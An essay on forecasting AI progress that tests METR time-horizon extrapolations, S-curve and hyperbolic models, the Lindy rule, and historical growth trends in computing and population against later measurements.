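METR added Claude Opus 4.5, the first model above the implied ceiling of three and a half hours, to its results on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper came out. Aigazine's *AI models now handle 5-hour software tasks autonomously* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes. The confidence interval ran from just under 2 hours to over 20, so this model alone could not rule out the ceiling.

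The next results fit a plateau less well. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours after a later correction, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). This was more than three times the implied ceiling. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

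METR's measurements have weaknesses, but these don't vindicate the predicted plateau. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would also shift the earlier models' horizons, and therefore the predicted ceiling. METR also switched to a larger set of tasks in January, so the old and new figures aren't perfectly comparable.

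The seven-month exponential also predicted the outcome poorly. Extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it gives a horizon of about three and a half hours for February 2026, close to the S-curve's ceiling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a shorter doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which gives about four hours. Both forecasts were far too low for Claude Opus 4.6. The February results therefore count against a plateau in 2025 without showing that growth is exponential.

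Measuring AI progress by time horizon can create an apparent levelling-off. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If underlying ability improved steadily, the time horizon would rise quickly and then slow down, and an analyst could mistake the slowdown for the top of an S-curve.

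### Stacked S-curves

The idea behind the two-component model has better historical support than the fitted dates. Long trends often consist of several S-curves, with a new technology taking over as the old one levels off. For example, *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) attributes the rise in accelerator energy mainly to new kinds of machine rather than to improvements in existing ones. The airspeed record also rose through new kinds of engine, and it stopped rising when nobody funded the next one.

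Ge and colleagues prove that when the components multiply together and no new ones arrive, overall growth slows each time a component levels off. Suppose three components each grow at 10% a year and level off one after another. Their product grows at about 33% a year at first, then 21%, then 10%, and finally stops. Growth therefore starts to slow long before the last component reaches its ceiling. To keep the overall rate constant, researchers have to add a new component about as often as an old one levels off.

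Predicting that step-by-step reasoning will level off is therefore of limited use to a forecaster who can't also predict whether something of similar importance will follow. Ge and colleagues say that this second prediction requires knowledge of the field, and they leave it to others. A smooth trend over many past breakthroughs is some evidence that more will come, but it doesn't guarantee the next one.

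### The Lindy rule

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposes a default for people who don't trust any model of how AI progress works. Under the Lindy rule, a trend that has lasted a years will last at least x more with probability

a/(a + x)

The reasoning is that an observer probably comes across a trend at no special moment, so the fraction of its life already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend of age a lasts at least x more years exactly when that fraction is at most a/(a + x), which has probability a/(a + x).

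Alexander dates the era of scaling up AI models to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The formula therefore gives a 7/9 chance that it lasts at least two more years and a 22% chance that it ends sooner. The chance that it ends within seven years is 50%, so seven more years is the median, though Alexander calls it the average. The mean is infinite because the formula gives very long trends so much weight.

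The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. If it began with the revival of neural networks around 2012, it is 14 years old and has a 12.5% chance of ending within two years. The chance is 40% if it began in 2023, when METR's faster trend starts, and 50% if it began with the first reasoning models in 2024. The rule doesn't specify which start date is right or how the trend will end. Alexander's version predicts when the trend will change shape, so the 22% includes the chance that progress speeds up.

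The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People ask whether a trend will last when it has become impressive or seems to be in trouble, so their timing may be unrepresentative.

The stalls in memory, processors and disks provide a rough comparison. They imply about a 2.5% chance of a stall each year, or 5% over two years. That is far below the 22% that the Lindy rule gives for a seven-year-old trend, but the rule also gives 5% for a 38-year-old trend, which is close to the average age at which these three stalled. The comparison is therefore consistent with the rule for old trends. It can't test the rule for young trends, because the sample leaves out those that ended after seven years. A proper test would need a list of technologies chosen when their trends were seven years old, before anyone knew how they would turn out.

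The most serious objection is that AI progress uses up resources. A geyser, Alexander's example, can stay quiet for another century without using up any. If developers have to triple their spending every year to stay on trend, another seven years would require spending 2,187 times as much. The Lindy rule gives the trend a 50% chance of lasting that long, which is hard to believe unless better algorithms or automated research make most of the extra spending unnecessary. Alexander recommends the rule only for complete ignorance, and forecasters know something about data centre costs.

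That kind of knowledge can support a forecast based on a mechanism. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributed part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. The post predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Unlike a fitted ceiling, this prediction depends on a quantity that developers can measure before progress slows. The outcome may be harder to check. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

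## Has any technology kept improving faster than exponentially?

Computing improved faster than exponentially from the nineteenth century to the early 2000s, and world population grew that way until the 1960s. In both cases, the percentage growth rate later fell. The computing record looks more like two sudden increases in the rate of progress than like steady acceleration. This matters for takeoff forecasts because steady acceleration can be extrapolated, but a sudden increase that depends on the next invention can't.

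### A century and a half of computing

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) collects prices and performance for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. The paper's unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted cost of a unit fell about seven-trillion-fold, an average of roughly 17% a year, though the rate was far from steady.

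| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | 52% |
| After 1995 | 46% |

These rates come from a regression that allows the slope to change every ten years from 1945. Progress sped up sharply around 1945, slowed for three decades, sped up again around 1985 and then slowed slightly. On a smooth superexponential curve, each rate would instead be higher than the one before. Only the two increases in the rate are clearly statistically significant.

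The obvious explanation for the first increase is that electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators in the 1940s. Mechanical calculators had been perhaps ten times better than a skilled clerk. Manufacturers had made about 8,200 of them by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, but the typical cost of computing in 1900–1939 was only about a third lower than in the late nineteenth century. This fits poorly with Wright's law, because cumulative production grew more than a hundredfold while cost fell little.

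The second increase is harder to explain. It may reflect another change of technology, since personal computers were replacing larger machines in the 1980s. But Nordhaus stresses that computers kept the same basic architecture throughout, with microprocessors descended from a 1971 Intel chip. He found such rapid progress within one design puzzling, and he did not explain the earlier slowdown either.

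Part of the pattern could come from changes in how computing power was measured. The early figures measure the speed of addition, those from about 1944 use broader formulas, and those from 1984 onwards increasingly use benchmark programs, so both increases coincide with a change in method. As a check, Nordhaus had a modern computer do plain additions and multiplications. By this test it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion in the linked series, so the changes in method hadn't distorted the total much. The test can't show whether the series places the gains in the right decades.

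Estimates for machines built before 1945 vary by up to a factor of three. Over almost a century, an error that large changes the yearly rate by only about one percentage point, far too little to remove the break in 1945.

Progress then slowed again. Blok's *Trends in Computing* (2011, with later updates) tracked the prices of computer components and found a dramatic slowdown in the data up to 2021. This fits the stalls in processors, disks and memory.

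### Steady acceleration or a change of slope?

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* is a more formal test of the same question. Its six series cover data storage, data transmission and calculation, each measured both in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues fitted each series with

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants. As λ approaches zero, this becomes an exponential. If λ is negative, it is a hyperbola whose doubling time shrinks by 0.69 × |λ| years every year. With λ = −0.1, for example, the doubling time would shorten by 25 days a year, and a technology that now doubled every two years would reach infinity in 29 years.

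The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant for all six series, but the dates of infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful. Nagy and colleagues then compared the hyperbola with three other curves, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

| Curve | Parameters, including two for the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Rejected for all six series |
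| Hyperbola | 5 | Better than the exponential for all six |
| Double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially | 5 | Worse score than the hyperbola for four |
| Two exponentials joined at a break | 6 | Better score than the hyperbola for five |

The last three scored so similarly that Nagy and colleagues declined to rank them. The data therefore show that growth sped up, but not whether it sped up continuously or just once. The difference matters greatly for a forecast, because only the hyperbola reaches infinity, while a series that has changed slope once may grow at a constant rate from then on.

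The way Nagy and colleagues built the series makes some acceleration likely. Each series tracks only record holders, so the one for storage passes from punch cards to magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks. Suppose each technology improves at its own constant rate. A new technology that starts behind can take the lead only by improving faster, so the record speeds up whenever the lead changes, even if no single technology accelerates. Buyers benefit just as much, but the next speed-up won't happen until someone invents a faster-improving replacement.

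Nagy and colleagues preferred not to treat the breaks as technological revolutions. They also expected the two-exponential curve to forecast poorly, because a trend that has changed once may change again. But a hyperbola has the same weakness unless something causes its growth rate to keep rising. In an appendix, they offered one possible cause. They assumed that each innovation needs many separate steps and arrives when the last one is finished. Performance then grows hyperbolically if there is a latest possible date for finishing, but that condition is about as hard to justify as the infinite performance it leads to.

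They also warned that all these fits were in-sample and might not predict the future. The paper is from April 2011, shortly after the prices of disks and memory had begun to fall more slowly. A forecaster who relied on a hyperbola for storage costs would have expected them to fall faster. An exponential is safer over a few decades, and Farmer and Lafond suggest, based on the computing record, that Moore's law holds only over periods of about 50 years or less.

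### The end of the world on 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerned people, not machines. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore grow faster in percentage terms, not slower. In their model, the growth rate is a₀N^(1/k), where N is population and a₀ and k are constants, so

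dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical deviation from the data was about 7%. Because the exponent is almost 1, population doubles whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that it would have doubled every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

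The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The estimated date had an error of plus or minus five and a half years. The formula was a serious model and can be compared with United Nations population estimates.

| Middle of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
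|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

For more than thirty years, the formula seemed to underestimate world population. Umpleby wrote in *Science* in 1987 that population was "still ahead of schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the same of 1994. But by 2023, the formula's prediction was almost seven times the actual population.

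The growth rate showed the divergence much earlier than the population level did. According to the formula, the rate should have risen from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.8% in 1980 and 1.3% in 2000. It dropped below the formula's rate in the 1970s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also dates the visible divergence to late in that decade. Population stayed above the formula's values for almost twenty more years because it had started above them. Tests of superexponential forecasts should therefore examine growth rates as well as levels.

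The forecast failed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. Technology kept improving and food production grew, so larger populations could support themselves, as the model predicted. But the model also assumed that population growth would keep speeding up as living conditions improved.

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected society to find a way to control its population. The doomsday paper ends by calling for such a control, a "peoplo-stat". Its prediction is still a fair test of the hyperbola as a forecasting formula.

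Other curves fitted the same history but gave very different dates. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette estimated that their curve would reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. *End of the world in 2026?*, an interactive version of the model, shows that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. The original paper's margin of error of five and a half years assumed that its equation was right.

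Even the acceleration before 1960 may not have followed a single curve. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots the inverse of population against time, which turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line heading for zero. The line fits from about 1700 to 2000. Around 1693, the number of people added each year rose about fourfold from the earlier trend, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. So population growth, like computing, seems to have changed pace suddenly at least once.

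After 2000, the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko fits a curve that stays finite and predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) gives a population of about 8.3 billion for October 2026, slightly above that peak. The comparison is close because Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations figures.

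### Has world output grown hyperbolically?

World output matters more for takeoff than population, because richer societies can pay for more research even if they have fewer children. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that output from the year 1 to 1973 followed a quadratic hyperbola, proportional to 1/(t₀ − t)², where t₀ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Output would follow this curve if population followed a simple hyperbola and output per person rose in proportion to population.

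David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known recent version. Roodman fitted world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 with a model in which the growth rate rises with the level of output and random shocks accumulate, much as they do in Farmer and Lafond's random walk. The model gives a range of dates at which output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the long-run growth process is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output, and concludes that we shouldn't automatically assume steady growth over the next century.

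*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) questions the evidence for faster-than-exponential growth. Many early population estimates are little better than guesses, and estimates of early output usually rest on them. Garfinkel thinks the data also fit thousands of years of slow growth, with no clear rise in the rate, followed by one great acceleration around the Industrial Revolution.

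In Yakovenko's fit, population grew by about 0.036% a year before 3000 BCE. If one of two estimates a thousand years apart is wrong by a factor of two, the measured growth rate changes by 0.07 percentage points, about twice the rate itself. No statistical method can recover a gradual acceleration from estimates that rough unless the errors happen to cancel out.

The recent data are much better, and they count against a smooth hyperbola. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s but has grown by closer to 3% in recent decades. Growth has still accelerated since prehistory, as modern rates are far higher than any that ancient societies could have sustained. Garfinkel objects to the idea that this acceleration followed a single law that will continue to hold. If history contains only one industrial revolution, forecasters have one example of a great acceleration and very little information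 about when to expect another.

### Sudden jumps above the trend

A technology can also get far ahead of its trend in a single step. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier rate of progress would have taken to produce it. If the record for ship length had been rising by one metre a year and a new ship beat it by 100 metres, that would count as a jump of about 100 years.

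AI Impacts found ten events with a well-supported jump of more than 100 years in at least one measure.

| Kind of technology | Jumps of more than 100 years |
|---|---|
| Large structures and ships | Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BCE), the steamship *Great Eastern* (1858), George Washington Bridge (1931) |
| Crossing the Atlantic | First telegraph cable (1858), second telegraph cable (1866), first non-stop flight (1919), first intercontinental missile (1958) |
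| Weapons and materials | Paris Gun (1918), nuclear weapons (1945), the superconductor YBCO (1987) |

None of the ten is a computing trend. Several depended on a new physical principle. The telegraph replaced ships for carrying messages, and nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive. Others happened because someone decided to build something unusually large.

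AI Impacts looked for trends in which a jump seemed likely, so its count of ten events in 38 trends overstates how common jumps are. Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes large ones easier to find in slow-moving technologies. Bridge spans had grown so slowly that one ambitious project could add a century of progress. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, a 100-year jump would require 171 doublings at once, and even a tenfold leap would count as less than two years of progress. The survey therefore can't rule out leaps in AI that would be very important in practice.

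A jump also differs from superexponential growth in that it raises the level of a curve once, and progress may then continue at the old rate. A jump in AI capabilities might therefore not lead to a takeoff, which could also happen without one if each improvement made the next come a little sooner.

### What a superexponential forecast needs

Growth keeps accelerating only if higher output repeatedly leads to faster improvement. In the population models, more people produce more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people. Johansen and Sornette show that population growth can accelerate dramatically when linked in this way to capital, research and technology, even if it wouldn't by itself. After the 1960s, ideas and output kept growing, but families no longer responded to prosperity by having more children. No one could have predicted that change from the earlier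 population figures.

The loop also needs inputs that can keep up. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* cites a warning by the investor Steve Jurvetson that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years, a rate that would multiply it about a thousandfold in 30 years. Chip sales can pay for this only while they grow fast enough, and a forecaster can't tell whether they will from a hyperbola fitted to performance. The forecaster would have to track the cost of each input separately and check that the gains from progress can cover it.

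Automated AI research could restore the link from economic output to the number of researchers, which broke in the population model, because a company can use its revenue to run more artificial researchers even if the population isn't growing. Those researchers still need chips and electricity. Unless better software reduces the need for both fast enough, how quickly their number grows depends on how quickly people can build factories and power plants.

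## How well have extrapolations of AI capability done so far?

The best-known extrapolation of AI capability predicted too little progress. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend by a year gave a horizon of about three hours for February 2026, but METR measured about twelve. Faster progress and a change in METR's tasks each explain some of the gap, but the measurements are too noisy to say how much each contributed.

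### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It usually collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to each project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

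Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. For each model, METR fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are constants. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. The same model would succeed on 77% of 32-minute tasks and on 23% of tasks that take eight and a half hours. The equation is logistic, but it describes how success falls as tasks get longer. It puts no ceiling on progress over time.

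A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks it tried that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. A time horizon therefore mostly shows what share of tasks of a given length a model can do.

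The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. Release dates play no part in calculating the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than a product of the method. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* adds that many other curves for success against task length would give the same exponential trend. Ge and colleagues quote an R² of 0.98 for the original line, meaning that it accounted for 98% of the variation, but this was measured on the same data used to fit the line.

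### Scoring the seven-month trend

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the leading model when METR published its trend. A simple out-of-sample test starts from that model's time horizon and doubles it every seven months. METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and re-measured some of the models, so the forecast can be scored against both the original and the revised measurements. The figures below are in minutes, with METR's 95% intervals in brackets.

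| Later record holder | Forecast, original tasks | Measured, original tasks | Forecast, revised tasks | Measured, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 66 | 94 (48–165) | 71 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 95 | 138 (68–281) | 102 | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 134 | 173 (81–411) | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 136 | 289 (110–1,268) | 146 | 320 (170–729) |
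| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | | | 185 | about 720 (318–3,960) |

Every model did better than the forecast. On the original tasks, all four forecasts are inside the models' intervals, so the seven-month trend looks acceptable. On the revised tasks, all four are below the intervals. The forecast for GPT-5 is too low by a factor of 1.4 on the original tasks and 2.1 on the revised tasks, though the model is the same. The revised result is slightly weaker evidence against the trend than it seems, because the starting point is also uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval on the revised tasks runs from 32 to 106 minutes.

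The forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 was too low by a factor of 3.9. The seven-month trend would not have reached twelve hours until about March 2027, some 14 months after a model did. Given the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the trend could have been late by 5 to 31 months.

An error of that size is not unusual for a fast-moving technology. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of about a factor of 3.5 over the same period for a technology that improves 3.3-fold a year and has a six-year record. This assumes that the link they found between speed of improvement and volatility still holds for a technology improving more than twice as fast as any in their data. The trend was therefore about as inaccurate as we should expect an exponential forecast to be.

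People who expected a sudden speed-up did worse at first. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by then. The best model's horizon was a little over two hours. He estimated a doubling time of around 135 days in 2025, against 210 historically, and described progress as somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

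### Revised tasks and a faster trend

The January revision, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the old version was confusing or easy to cheat on. It also switched to different software to run the tests. The doubling time depends on the tasks and the starting year.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
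|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly moved, partly because METR reused its old results for the oldest models instead of re-testing them. The recent trend became steeper because horizons fell for early models (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) and rose for late ones (by 55% for GPT-5). METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which can easily happen without a fixed rule for selecting tasks. It considers the new set better overall, but the revision shows that the recent doubling time can change by a fifth without any new models.

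METR published another update on 20 November 2026, in which Kinniment and colleagues assessed abilities relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new task set includes much longer tasks. Faisal cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and Faisal's article misstates METR's original doubling time as four months instead of seven.

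If a working week is 40 hours, the update provides another rough test. The March 2025 trend predicted a horizon of about 8 hours by that day. The January 2026 trends, extended from Claude Opus 4.5, give 36 hours for the trend since 2023 (a 131-day doubling time) and about 90 hours for the trend since 2024 (89 days). The trend since 2023 came closest, and the trend since 2024, which used the fewest models, overshot by about a factor of two. But METR had changed the tasks again, so a close match may be partly luck.

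Ajeya Cotra's forecasts had a similar history. On 14 January 2026, she gave a median estimate of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Five weeks later, METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the best time horizon on tasks like METR's would be above 100 hours at the end of the year. She had joined METR by then and knew how noisy the result was, but she thought ten more months at the recent pace would easily take models past 24 hours.

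The November figure of about 40 hours is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. It is about 1.7 times her January median but less than half her revised guess from March, so the January median has been closer so far. This comparison is also rough because the tasks differ, and the year isn't quite over.

### One accelerating curve or a change of slope?

A single exponential no longer fits the whole record well, but at least two curves with shrinking doubling times do. The table compares three curves that start from GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 and reach 40 hours in November 2026. The single exponential doubles every 5.8 months. The broken exponential doubles every 7 months until February 2025 and every 3.6 months after that. The accelerating curve takes 8.3 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 5% less time than the one before.

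| | Measured | Single exponential | Broken exponential | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | 12 min | 4.3 min | 3.8 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 min (32–106) | 3.3 hours | 43 min | 77 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–66) | 13 hours | 6.4 hours | 7.5 hours |
| November 2028 | | 710 hours | 4,100 hours | 9,700 hours |
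| November 2030 | | 13,000 hours | 410,000 hours | 130 million hours |

The single exponential misses GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by a factor of more than three. The other two curves stay inside every model's interval. Among these models, the two curves differ most at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by a factor of 1.8, while that model's interval spans a factor of more than three. By 2030 they differ by a factor of about 300, and the accelerating curve reaches infinity in 2032.

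More careful fits have the same problem. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and finds that they are similar over the past but give very different forecasts. Their scores for predicting left-out observations are nearly the same. METR did reject a hyperbola in favour of an exponential in March 2025, but most of the evidence for a speed-up has arrived since then. The revised data contain only 11 models that set a record on release, and forecasters have to rely on the last few to judge whether growth is still accelerating.

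Outside evidence slightly favours a break. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examines four measures of capability and finds a clear acceleration in several of them around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, because developers can train these models most easily where a computer can check the answer.

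If one new training method caused the speed-up, AI's history resembles that of computing, which sped up in two sudden steps. The accelerating curve would instead require a cause that grows stronger with each doubling. AI's own contribution to research could be such a cause, but we can't tell from the time horizons alone.

### Noise at the top of the scale

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the longest tasks in the January set take people about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, so METR had little evidence of where the model's limit was. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

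METR (2026) soon revised the 14.5-hour estimate to 12 hours after finding a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme estimates. The correction cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

METR's 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, depends partly on the model's results on the hardest tasks. This is because the fitted curve has only two constants, so those results affect its whole shape. METR (2026) explained in January that a model which improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter and crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

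Human times are also least certain for the longest tasks, which now matter most. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

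ErnestScribbler tested how much this matters in a reanalysis published on 29 November. METR treats each human time as exact and leaves out failed attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error could shift them by the factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

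If every estimate of how long a task takes humans is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor as well. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the whole line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. A forecast of how fast horizons grow is therefore safer than a forecast of when they will reach a particular length, such as a working month.

The slope would change if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. METR may have assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data. If METR's times were right for one-hour tasks, but a typical professional needed 24 hours for the tasks METR lists at twelve, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would be 24 hours. The doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 would then fall from 3.2 months to 2.5.

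Nguyen and Fithian's analysis raises a different doubt about the units. It allows a nonlinear relationship between human time and difficulty for AI, and it predicts results on unseen tasks better than METR's method does. They also estimate each model's general ability on a scale unrelated to hours. After rescaling, these estimates are almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than their own improved horizons are. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability at software tasks, but its labels in minutes and hours are less trustworthy.

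The tasks are cleaner than most work, since they are self-contained and a program can check the result. METR had rated its original tasks for messiness, meaning features that make real work harder than a test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in that data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Even with a low success rate, though, progress on messy tasks could be equally fast from a lower starting point. METR says it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different absolute levels.

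### Why test scores produce false S-curves

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. Such a score has to level off even if ability never does. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount c every year, and the odds of a correct answer grow exponentially with ability. If the score is 50% in year 0, it is

100 / (1 + e^(−ct))

in year t, which is a logistic curve. The levelling-off comes entirely from the scale. An analyst who fitted an S-curve to these scores would get an excellent fit and correctly predict a ceiling of 100%, but would learn nothing about the limits of AI.

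MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics, is an example of this. Random guessing scores 25%, and Lee puts the practical maximum at about 93% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, a gain of about 15 points a year. GPT-4o then scored 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, so gains in the raw score had slowed to about 2 points a year.

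Progress looks different when the scores are rescaled so that 25% counts as zero and 93% as perfect. The odds of success then rise from 9 to 1 for GPT-4 to 15 to 1 for GPT-4o and 23 to 1 for GPT-4.1, an increase of about 60% each time. That is slower than the roughly threefold yearly rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but far from a standstill. However, the result depends heavily on the assumed maximum. The last increase is 90% if the maximum is 92% and about 40% if it is 94%, so a forecaster can't tell slow progress from fast when scores are near the top of a test.

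When models approach the maximum score on a test, developers write a harder one, and scores start climbing again. On Humanity's Last Exam, published in early 2025 to replace tests like MMLU, the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% by April 2026. The steep middle of the curve can also mislead, by making steady progress look like a sudden breakthrough. Time horizons have no maximum, so they don't flatten as test scores do. When models outgrow METR's tasks, the confidence intervals widen instead, which at least shows readers that the estimates have become less certain.

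### Epoch's index and the price of a score

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with the problem by combining many tests into one scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method uses models that took several tests to jointly estimate how difficult each test is and how able each model is. Suppose one model scores 20% on a hard test and another scores 50%. If the weaker model scores 90% on an easier test that separates models equally sharply, the same difference in ability would give the stronger model about 97%. The scale therefore treats a gain of 30 points on the first test and 7 on the second as the same improvement, and it can continue after both tests become too easy.

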